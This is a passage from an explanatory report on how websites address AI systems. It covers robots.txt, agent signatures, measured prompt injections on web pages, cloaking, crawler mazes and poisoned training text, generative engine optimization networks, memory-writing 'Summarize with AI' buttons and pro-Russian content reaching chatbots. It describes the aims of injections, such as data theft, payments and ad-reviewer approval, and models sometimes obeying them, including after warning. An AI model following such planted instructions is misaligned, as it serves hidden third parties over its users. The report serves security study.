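The judge's reasoning goes against the claim that a user's permission is enough. But the order concerned password-protected parts of Amazon's site, and Amazon had told Perplexity directly to stay out. Robots.txt mostly concerns pages that anyone can open. In an earlier case between the data company hiQ and LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit found that collecting public pages probably doesn't violate the same federal law. A news site that relies on robots.txt would therefore have a much weaker claim than Amazon.

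### An agent that looks like Chrome

Consent signals that depend on a visitor's name don't work when the visitor identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Suppose a site's robots.txt disallows ChatGPT-User, and a web agent arrives with Chrome's user agent string. No group in the file names that agent. The asterisk group would cover it if it counted as a crawler, but browsers don't request robots.txt. The owner also can't block the string at the server without blocking everyone who uses Chrome.

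Signals that name a use would fit agents better. For example, a publisher can set `ai-input=no` in Cloudflare's Content Signals to refuse the use of a page in AI answers, whatever name the visiting software gives. The agent's developer would still have to make the agent check for the signal and act on it.

Some agents identify themselves. Google-Agent includes its name in its user agent string, and Google publishes its network addresses. ChatGPT's agent uses a cryptographic signature instead. The software developer Simon Willison published one of its requests, which had the user agent string of Chrome on a Mac. Only an additional signed header identified the request as coming from chatgpt.com.

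### What a signature proves

The IETF is developing a standard for such signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current draft. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes that address. The site's server gets the public key from the address, checks the signature and can keep the key for later visits. An impostor can copy the address but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

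However, someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to send it again. If the signature covers only the site's name, it remains valid for any page on the site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. But the signature on the ChatGPT request that Willison published covered the specific page and expired after an hour.

A valid signature shows that whoever sent the request holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the site has authorized the visit. It doesn't authenticate the user either. A site could therefore verify that a request came from ChatGPT's agent and still have no way to check that a person had asked for the page, which the claimed exemption from robots.txt depends on.

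Sites also have difficulty identifying who is using a rented browser. In 2025 Cloudflare created a category for signed agents, and Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names ChatGPT agent and Browserbase among its first members. A signature from Browserbase identifies the company that supplies the browser, so it wouldn't have shown whether Perplexity was the customer using it. Cloudflare has since proposed that intermediaries add a header stating which company they act for and how that company will use the content, but a site would have to trust the intermediary to fill it in truthfully.

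Signing is also voluntary and can put the agents that do it at a disadvantage. A site that wants no agents can easily block a signed one, while an unsigned agent with Chrome's user agent string may pass as a person. Cloudflare's plan to block agents by default on new customers' pages with ads would first affect the agents that Cloudflare recognizes. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that sites could detect many of the rest by how they type and scroll, which would reduce the advantage of hiding. Without such detection, signatures will probably help most on sites that want agents as customers, such as shops.

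## How many web pages contain instructions for AI systems?

About eight web pages in every million contained an explicit instruction to AI systems in October 2025, according to the largest count so far. The true number is higher, because the count includes only instructions that use known phrases. Most of the counted instructions came from the sites' own operators, who often wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or spoil the data those systems collect. Only a handful tried to steal data, and the models tested rarely followed the instructions.

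### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for instructions to AI systems. A host is a server name such as blog.example.com, so one site can have several. They drew on research papers, security blogs and documented attacks for phrases typical of prompt injection, then varied the verbs and nouns to get 3,963 search phrases.

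The search produced 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials, news stories and security documentation that quoted the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches, reviewed them by hand, and kept only those that worked as instructions to an AI system. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts.

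To find more examples, the researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by network address, so they can find servers that no web page links to. This raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added cases can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only servers that matched a search phrase. But most of the study's other percentages describe all 15,387 instructions.

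The instructions are repetitive. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, grouping instructions that differ only in details such as a number or a topic, and 54 templates account for 95% of cases. One template, which tells a model to repeat a fixed text endlessly, is on 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts with instructions, and nearly always on only one page per host. Its origin is unknown, but the pattern looks like a default that one company or program set for many sites, as Shoptet did with its AI opt-out. Another template is on 1,463 pages of just two hosts. If the owners of those hosts removed it, the overall rate would fall from about eight pages per million to about seven.

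Site owners who write instructions against AI systems are probably more likely than others to refuse Common Crawl's crawler, so its archive may well be missing some of the sites where such instructions are most common.

### Refusals written as commands

Site operators introduced 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% came from people or companies that post on a platform, for example in job advertisements, and 2% came from visitors' comments. Security researchers often picture prompt injection as an outsider planting text on somebody else's page, which does not describe most of these cases.

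Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by meaning and then labeled their aims by hand. An instruction can have several aims, so the counts for each aim add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI system's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
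| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of the disruption seems meant to protect content, although the study classifies it as offensive. Disruption appears on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts have both. One site's AI opt-out asks AI systems for random output and declares that any company training on its content gives up its own intellectual property. Nearly all the disruptive instructions ask for meaningless or endless text. Only 157 contain destructive commands, such as deleting a database, which a model could carry out only if it had access to a computer system.

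Some instructions help detect AI visitors, which consent signals cannot do. Most of these are requests for an AI system to include a telltale phrase in a form, forum post or job application, so that the recipient knows software wrote it. Another 598 are requests for the system to fetch a particular web address, which leaves a record in the owner's log.

An instruction in the page, unlike a rule in robots.txt, is aimed at the model itself and can take effect after a crawler has ignored every other signal. But the page's owner can't control which model reads it, so an instruction meant for a training crawler may just as easily reach an assistant summarizing the page for a reader.

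Attempts to improve a reputation are less common and more concentrated. Of these, 1,040 promote a product or other content and appear on only 35 hosts. Another 542, on two hosts, are demands that AI systems cite a page as a source, and 48 are meant to make hiring software favor a job candidate. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the developer's hidden instructions and four target secrets such as passwords or access keys.

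Instructions for AI systems are least common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most common on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. AI opt-outs, by contrast, are most common on popular sites. Large publishers can also use firewalls, lawyers and licensing deals, which may be why few of them include instructions for AI systems.

### Text that people don't see

About 87% of the instructions are invisible to a person who opens the page, but they are less deceptive than that figure suggests. Most of them, 70% of all the instructions, are in places that browsers never display, such as HTTP headers, comments in the page's code, and data meant for search engines. Another 2,703 instructions (18%) are in page text that the author concealed, for example by making it the same color as the background or covering it with another element.

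Only the concealed text clearly hides something from people who would otherwise have read it. Headers are a normal place to put messages for machines, and the IETF's draft Content-Usage signal can also go there. Just over half of the instructions are in headers, mostly under invented names such as X-AI. Many of these probably never reach a model, because programs that convert pages to text normally discard headers.

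Among the instructions the researchers could classify, 98% were invisible to people and 236 were visible. They couldn't classify the others because the pages had changed or failed to load when they opened them in a browser in January 2026.

Many of the pages had contained instructions for at least a year. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction, as did 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier. Even if every page without a year-old copy were new, the one-year figure would be 59%.

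These figures don't measure how long an instruction usually lasts, because the researchers started with pages that still had one in October 2025. An instruction posted in January 2025 and deleted that June would not be in the sample. The check in January 2026 suggests faster turnover for some types. About a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had gone by then, often because a job advertisement or product listing had expired. Instructions in headers probably last longer, since an operator sets them once for a whole server.

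### How often models obey

For the 5,200 trials mentioned earlier, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it. They gave every page to each model in four formats and read all the summaries to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead.

| Format | Model obeyed | Run failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
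| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Outline of the page's structure, made by a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text gives the worst results because converting a page to text removes the styling that makes a sentence invisible and leaves only the wording. A model given the HTML may infer from that styling that the sentence isn't meant for the page's readers.

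Runs failed mainly when a page was too long for the model to take in, and a failed run can't count as following the instructions. But these failures explain little of the difference, because excluding them would raise the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%. The browser outline rarely caused failures and had the same low rate, which also makes it unlikely that models ignored the instructions simply because HTML pages are longer. However, the outline may have omitted some of the hidden text, so some models may never have received the instructions.

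The plain-text rate of 3.9% may be too low for a similar reason. If the sample included instructions from headers, the plain-text versions of those pages didn't contain them, and the rate among instructions that reached the model would be higher.

Small models, with up to eight billion parameters, followed the planted instructions 8% of the time on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all formats, the two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed them in five of 800 trials. These two models warned about the instructions in 25% of trials, while small models did so in 5%. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

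An agent that opened random pages from the archive would meet an instruction about once in 124,000 pages. If it read the pages as plain text and obeyed at the average rate, it would follow an instruction on roughly one page in three million. This estimate is very rough, because the trials gave rare instructions the same weight as common ones and tested summaries rather than agents that click and buy. More importantly, an attacker puts an instruction where an agent is likely to look, not on a random page. The success rate of deliberate attacks in the laboratory doesn't measure how often models obey what is already online.

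### Two security companies look for attackers

Google published its own scan in April 2026, also based on Common Crawl. It searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether suspicious text fit the rest of the page, and checked the results by hand. Most of what it found was harmless or defensive. Some site owners asked AI systems to add context to their summaries, and others asked them to stay away. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes a prank that made assistants tweet like a baby bird. One site led AI systems to a page that never finished loading.

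A few instructions were attempts to steal data or delete files. Google judged these attempts crude and unlikely to succeed, and found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Some of the search promotion was more elaborate and seemed to come from automated marketing software.

The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen cases or thousands, and one site owner who copied an instruction onto many pages could have caused much of it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concluded from this scan and a report by the security company Forcepoint that the open web is slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. The growth may be real, but it started from a very low level.

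Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described individual attacks in March 2026. The most elaborate was a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the page as an advertisement, hidden in many different ways in case some failed. Unit 42 considers it the first reported attempt of this kind on an AI ad reviewer, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a system in use.

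The instructions in twelve other cases include sending $5,000 to a PayPal account, buying running shoes, and, on a copy of a betting site, recommending that copy as the official site. Others are much less threatening, such as a request for the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates each case by the harm it would do if it succeeded, so a crude joke about deleting a database gets the highest rating.

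Data destruction accounts for 14.2% of the aims in Palo Alto Networks' data, while destructive commands make up about 1% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. The company's data come from security monitoring, which probably captures more suspicious pages than a general web archive does. Its figures therefore help identify what attackers are trying to do, but are weak evidence about the web as a whole.

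Unit 42's report also shows why these searches need human review. It opens by asking AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it describes. This is an instruction to AI systems on a public web page, but it is meant to protect them.

### What a phrase search can't find

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions tell a model to abandon its current task. The method strongly influenced that result, because many of the search phrases were worded to find such instructions. A search for known phrases also misses instructions that are worded more subtly, written in other languages or placed inside images. Neither this study nor Google's scan covers most social media, where much of the content is behind a login.

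Persuasion is the largest gap in searches that use a list of phrases, because a flattering comparison contains no command to detect. Open guidance for AI systems is also easy to miss. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found llms.txt files on 1,144 of 6,648 popular domains. About 70 sites used the file to tell models to describe the site in a certain way, recommend certain products, or prefer the site's own pages to other sources. That is about 1% of the domains, far above 11 hosts per million, although the two studies covered different sites and counted different things.

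This polite kind of steering has some effect. Chen and colleagues had six open models answer 118 questions about these sites, with and without the relevant sentence from the file. Including the sentence raised the share of answers in line with it by about seven percentage points. Warning the models that the content was untrusted made such answers less common overall, but including the sentence still raised their share by about as much.

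A scan can also miss cloaking, in which a site shows automated visitors a different page from the one people see. Common Crawl stores only what a site sends to CCBot, so an instruction sent only to ChatGPT would not be in the archive.

To look for cloaking, Chen and colleagues requested the same pages under 16 identities within a minute or two, changing only the name the visitor gave or, in one case, the format it asked for. Because rotating headlines and ads also change pages, they requested each page three times as Chrome to measure its normal variation, and counted only differences that exceeded it. This reduced the false alarm rate, the share of sites that appeared to treat one Chrome visit differently from another, from 7.2% to 0.9%.

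In October 2026, a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of the popular sites, a refusal on 21% and a different page on 5%. Most of the different pages were harmless, such as a simpler version for any program that isn't a browser. Only four of 4,705 sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. Three of these introduced or explained documentation to AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent a bank's sponsored text to AI visitors but not to browsers or Googlebot. The researchers match this to a publicly reported case at Time.

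Cloaking therefore doesn't seem to hide a large number of instructions from ordinary scans. Among 77 sites whose pages for AI visitors contained typical steering phrases, 76 sent browsers the same text. However, Chen and colleagues could only claim to be ChatGPT-User. Their requests didn't come from OpenAI's network addresses, so they would have missed any site that showed its special page only to verified visitors. As a partial check, they sent Anthropic's real fetcher to 326 addresses. It reached 77% of the pages that had refused their imitation of it, which suggests that many of the refusals were aimed at impostors.

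### Decoys for unwelcome crawlers

Some site owners serve crawlers that ignore a refusal pages written only for them. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced a free, opt-in feature that does this. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that seems to disregard a site's rules, it adds links to the page that are invisible to human visitors. The links lead to a network of AI-generated pages, where the crawler spends time and computing power instead of collecting the site's real content.

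Cloudflare chose decoys because blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who may send it back in another form. The decoys also help identify bots. Few people would follow four invisible links in a row, so Cloudflare can record a visitor that does and use that record to protect other customers. The generated pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because the company didn't want to spread misinformation. They also include an instruction to search engines not to index them.

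According to Cloudflare's product documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, the links carry a tag that tells crawlers not to follow them, so only bots that ignore the tag enter the maze. The feature is a form of cloaking, since suspected scrapers receive links that other visitors don't. Neither Cloudflare document gives the number of sites that use it.

Nepenthes, a free program that a developer released in January 2025, is more hostile. According to the developer, quoted by OSnews, it generates an endless series of pages, each with dozens of links back into the series. The server sends the pages slowly to waste the crawler's time. Site owners can also fill the pages with babble, which a simple statistical program makes by imitating the word order of real text, in the hope of damaging any model trained on it. 404 Media reports that the developer calls the program deliberately malicious and suggests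 that owners use it either to surround their real pages with so many false ones that a crawler is unlikely to find the real ones, or to waste as much of the crawler's computing power as possible.

Some of this material has reached the archives that AI developers use. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked eight public addresses where Reddit users said such tools were running. Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of them in the first half of 2026. Of these, 495 came from the Nepenthes developer's own maze and 55 from a maze on a blogger's site.

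The other 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that produces text and code with deliberate mistakes. Its output is harder to recognize than babble. Reviewers found at least one error in 68% of the 322 documents they checked. But when Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a public filter for training data, 93.6% passed, almost the same share as for real code, because the filter mainly checks the code's form, not whether it works.

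The researchers also looked for Nepenthes pages in FineWeb, the training dataset built from Common Crawl. They searched two of its monthly collections, with more than 443 million documents, and found one page. They have little evidence that anyone other than the tools' developers uses them, because the developers run all three addresses that Common Crawl had captured.

These captures also show that decoys can catch crawlers that obey robots.txt. Common Crawl obeys it, but the file on the Nepenthes developer's site disallows only the download folders, not the maze. Poison Fountain answers every request with generated text, even a request for robots.txt, so a crawler finds no rules there and may fetch everything. An owner who wants to punish only crawlers that ignore a refusal has to disallow the decoy pages in robots.txt first.

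## Who writes content for AI answers to pick up, and does it work?

Shops, clinics, marketing agencies and pro-Russian propagandists publish pages for AI assistants to find and repeat. Assistants cite these pages, sometimes often, when a question is close to what the pages were written for. How much the pages change the answers is less certain, because most studies of working assistants can't show what the assistant would have answered without them.

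Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the commercial practice of writing or placing content so that AI answers mention, cite or recommend it.

### How a page gets into an answer

*Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the governance of GEO, describes how an AI assistant usually answers a question such as which office chair is best. A search system first picks out candidate pages, for example by matching keywords. It then ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the question and passes only the top few to a language model, which writes an answer from those pages and cites some of them.

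A chair maker has to get its page into the top few that the model answers from, and then get the model to favor the chair. Wen and colleagues treat these as two quantities to maximize. The first is the average similarity, Sim(q, b), between a piece of text b on the page and each question q that buyers are likely to ask. The second is the average gain in rank or exposure, U(q, t; C(q)), for the product t when the model answers q from the set of pages C(q).

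The cutoff makes the outcome sensitive to small changes. If the model receives ten pages, the page ranked eleventh can't influence the answer, but an edit that moves it up one place gives it a chance to. Wen and colleagues also reworded 30 questions slightly and gave both versions to seven OpenAI and Google models. With the Google models, every rewording changed which sites the answer cited. Some of that may be chance, since assistants' answers also vary when the same question is repeated.

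The first GEO study, by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2024, had a language model rewrite web pages. It reported that several changes made pages more visible, including adding statistics and citations, using the field's vocabulary, and writing more fluently and authoritatively. But it tested these changes on a fixed set of pages that the model was certain to receive, so it didn't test whether they help a page get retrieved. The four later academic studies that Wen and colleagues compare it with also leave out retrieval, and only one of the five tested working assistants.

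Marketing companies can't skip that step. They write versions of a text for many possible questions, post them on sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit, and keep querying the assistants to see which versions the answers pick up. They publish few of their results. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that academic results are hard to compare with one another, because one method may add a short phrase to a page while another rewrites all of it.

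### From clear writing to invented evidence

GEO ranges from ordinary good writing to fraud, and researchers disagree about where it becomes unacceptable. Wen and colleagues use truthfulness as the test, calling GEO benign if it seeks visibility with content that is true and easy to check, and malicious if it does so with invented statistics, fake endorsements or instructions planted for the model.

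In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard based on disclosure. They regard an unlabeled article that promotes a paying client as covert advertising, even if it is accurate, because Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable.

| Practice | Example | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear writing and honest structure | A chair maker puts the load limit at the top of the page and links to the test report | Yes |
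| Paid placement posing as independent advice | An agency publishes a list of the best chairs with its client in first place | No, according to Tang and colleagues, even if every statement is true |
| Fabricated evidence | The list cites a test that never took place | No, by either standard |

Wen and colleagues don't call the agency's list malicious if it is accurate, but they count undisclosed promotion among the main risks of GEO. A reader who sees the list on a website can at least look for signs of advertising, whereas an AI assistant may present the same ranking as its own advice.

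### A paid network on three Chinese platforms

In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast demonstrated a GEO service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Tang and colleagues traced such a service from the accounts that publish its articles to the answers that cite them. They first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor. One appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other on the news platform 360kuai.

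The researchers used those two accounts to find others. They collected each account's articles, had a language model pick out likely client names from the titles, and searched the platforms for those names. They searched for client names because a paid article has to name the client, and ordinary writers rarely post about the same little-known brand from several accounts on the same day. The researchers later added Baijiahao, the self-publishing platform of the search company Baidu.

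The researchers accepted an account into the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: promoting several clients, sharing a title with another account promoting the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Each accepted account could supply more names to search for, and the researchers stopped when they were finding few new accounts.

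This produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected the articles of 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. The researchers were certain of payment only for the two articles they had ordered themselves. Of these articles, 11% name an identified client in the title, and the researchers inferred the rest from the wording of titles, a text classifier or the account's history. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles.

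Of 65 accounts that the rule accepted, a reviewer judged that 60 belonged to the network, a precision of 92%. This check is weaker than it looks because the sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of them. The identified network may therefore include a fair number of unrelated accounts. It also leaves many out, since the researchers estimate that they found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach.

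The articles mostly advertise ordinary things such as bicycles, cat food, liver supplements and loans. The accounts often present themselves as news outlets or experts. The median account on Bilibili has nine followers, so the owners can hardly be writing for subscribers. Among the main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists and similar buying advice grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

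In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming the client, a bicycle brand, between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of the articles present a supposedly traditional ranking of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king.

### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put nine buyers' questions to nine assistants, usually three times each, and checked where the cited pages came from. They defined the network in three ways, so their main result is a range, from 4.5% to 20%.

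| Level | What counts as coming from the network | Share of 1,580 cited pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | Pages by an account in the network | 4.5% |
| Extended | Also pages with a matching title or a network account's byline | 7.2% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% |

The 20% is an upper limit because it includes genuine news and reviews that mention a client. The strict figure misses copies on other websites but includes some articles by real news outlets. Without those articles, it is 3.9%.

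The shares differ greatly between assistants. Baidu's Wenxin had 18% at the strict level and accounts for more than three quarters of all strict matches, mainly because it often cites Baidu's own Baijiahao. ChatGPT had no matches at the strict or extended level, and its 16% at the broad level consists entirely of pages that only name a client.

The researchers also chose questions that the network's articles target, so its share of the pages cited in all AI answers must be far smaller. They accessed ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs, using old models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to the current products.

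To find out whether the answers favored clients, the researchers asked eight assistants about 14 more products with long-running campaigns. The assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the category's leading brand in 68%. Although the paper's abstract calls such placements effective, Tang and colleagues caution that these rates show only an association. They didn't compare the clients with similar brands that hadn't bought articles, so some clients may have been named simply because they are popular.

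Publishing more articles didn't seem to help. The researchers found no relation between a client's number of placements and how often assistants named it, either among the 14 clients or in a separate test of 40 others. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five product categories, but in at most 17% in four others. Nobody knows why the rates differ so much between categories.

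Individual claims are easier to trace. Wenxin repeated the bicycle hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's Bilibili articles. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king instead and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network advertises. But 19 of 25 answers about a stock-advice client mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though some of the network's articles defend the company.

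### Judging accounts instead of articles

Tang and colleagues conclude that assistants can't defend themselves by checking content alone. A paid article reads like an ordinary one, and an answer can match its sources while repeating a claim that someone paid to plant in them. The wording of placements also changes. Rankings made up 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' placements in December 2025. After the March broadcast, which used ranked lists as its example, that share fell to 18% by September, and more titles took the form of a buyer's question. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

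They did not test a content filter, though, so this conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement. They labeled most of the placements by the wording of titles, which suggests that content still helps identify them. The harder problem is keeping a filter up to date with each new format without removing honest buying advice.

Coordination is harder to hide, at least for a campaign that depends on volume. Of 1,394 Bilibili titles that reappeared on Baijiahao, 49% did so within an hour. Different accounts also often posted about the same client in the same week. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, this happened in 61.5% of an account's active weeks, compared with 29.4% expected by chance.

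Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants count pages from such a cluster as one source, so that ten copies of a ranking aren't counted as ten independent opinions. They also want platforms to screen accounts. This should be easier for a platform, which has access to everything an account posts, than for an assistant that retrieves one article.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

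Some companies try to influence what an assistant remembers between conversations. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open an assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page, but also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. If the assistant complies, one click could affect its advice weeks later.

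Unlike the hidden instructions that web scans find, this text reaches the model as the user's own message, so a defense that trains models to treat web content as untrusted might not help.

Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons are easy to find.

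The report shows that companies are trying this, but not how common it is or how well it works. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined or how many people clicked them, and it didn't measure whether recommendations changed. It says the effect varies by assistant and over time, and that some behaviors reported earlier no longer occur.

### Labels and audits

Wen and colleagues worry most about hidden promotion combined with the wide use of a few assistants. A change in what one assistant retrieves can redirect many buyers at once, and those buyers can't see which pages it left out. Wen and colleagues propose that assistants explain why they chose their sources and offer another answer based on different sources. They also want outside auditors to ask the same questions daily for two weeks and then weekly, which they estimate would cost $50 to $300.

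Wen and colleagues' most contentious proposal is to label answers that rest on commercially influenced sources. Critics object that such labels would be unreliable and would reduce trust even in accurate pages. Wen and colleagues respond that assistants should add a label only when there are clear signs, such as affiliate links or sponsorship tags in a page's code. They also reject the argument that better filters will solve the problem, because filters look for false or malicious content, while much promotion is accurate.

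A cautious labeling rule would avoid most false alarms, but it would miss articles that hide who paid for them, as those in the Chinese network do. The labels would then fall mainly on publishers who disclose their sponsors, which could reward those who hide them. Wen and colleagues suggest that platforms also demote sources caught hiding payment. Platforms would need a way to catch these sources, such as the account-level tracing that Tang and colleagues used.

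### Does anyone read llms.txt?

An llms.txt file is the most open way to address AI systems, but they seem to read it very rarely. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence up to October 2026. Of about 38,000 domains with such a file in data from the analytics company Ahrefs, 97% received no recorded request for it in May. In a separate test, 15 AI tools were each given a page address three times, and none requested the site's llms.txt file.

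The files don't seem to bring more citations either. A commercial study of nearly 300,000 domains found no advantage for sites with one, and Google says its search engine ignores the file when ranking pages. Most of the paper's authors work at Google, but the request data come from other organizations.

These figures show only how seldom AI systems read the file. Qian and colleagues tested what happens when a model does read it, in a small experiment with 24 tasks on eight sites. They gave the model the same ordinary evidence each time and changed only the llms.txt material. When they included a file written to mislead, the model adopted the attacker's target in 21 of 24 answers. When they removed the prose from such a file and kept only its links, the model did not clearly adopt the target in any answer, though one answer could not be classified.

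Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect, about seven percentage points, but they used sentences from real sites' files, mostly harmless self-promotion. An llms.txt file therefore probably changes very few AI answers today. If a developer began feeding these files to a model, site owners would gain real influence over its answers. Removing the prose from the files looks like an easy precaution.

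### Does the Pravda network write for chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (February 2025) argued that the sites' most likely audience is software. The sites have no search function, and their layout is often broken. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the median Telegram channel linked from the sites had eight subscribers.

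The nonprofit called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing text in bulk so that language models will absorb it. Its evidence that this was the intent is circumstantial. The nonprofit also considers two other possible motives: saturating the internet with pro-Russian content, and making claims seem true by repeating them in many places.

Its best-known figure, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation. Researchers counted the articles published on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the count up to 97 sites and a full year. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the sampled articles. The true number could well be higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites.

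In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) went further and described those 3.6 million articles as "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", though nobody had measured that. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33% of 450 answers, rejected it in 48% and gave no useful answer in the rest.

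Two thirds of the prompts pushed the chatbots toward the false claim. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and added only a warning to be cautious. Only 56 answers linked to an article from the network. In the others, the chatbot may have got the claim from an outlet that the network copies.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argued instead that chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly when they run into a data void, a topic on which reputable sources have published little or nothing. On April 22, 2025, they ran 13 prompts repeatedly on four chatbots, from both Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

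The researchers reasoned that if the network had broadly influenced the chatbots, citations would appear in response to all kinds of prompts. Instead, all 34 citations appeared in response to very specific prompts, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to similar ones the team had written. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. This supports the data void explanation, but the study is small, and Microsoft's Copilot produced nearly all the citations.

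The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist who invents an event creates a data void, because no reputable outlet has covered it and the first pages about it will be the propagandist's own. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create such gaps deliberately. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. If the main problem is flooding the web, developers should block the network's domains, but if it is missing coverage, another network can fill the same gap after the first is blocked.

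### Newer tests of Russian propaganda

Tests from 2026 suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The think tank Demos studied claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

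| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, most prompts leading | 33% of 450 |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims | 5% of 416 |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organization | About 17% of 3,000 |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 71% for Mistral Large, 128 answers each |

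The rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams also scored answers differently. GDI, for example, counted contested claims as well as false ones. But its result fits the data void explanation, and it shows that a recent model can still repeat a claim when it finds little else on the subject.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report the results of a larger, automated audit published in December. Leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially when the questions were about Ukraine in general. When the chatbots presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Ordinary questions about the war are therefore unlikely to return propaganda, but the risk is much higher for questions about obscure rumors.

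### Propaganda in training data

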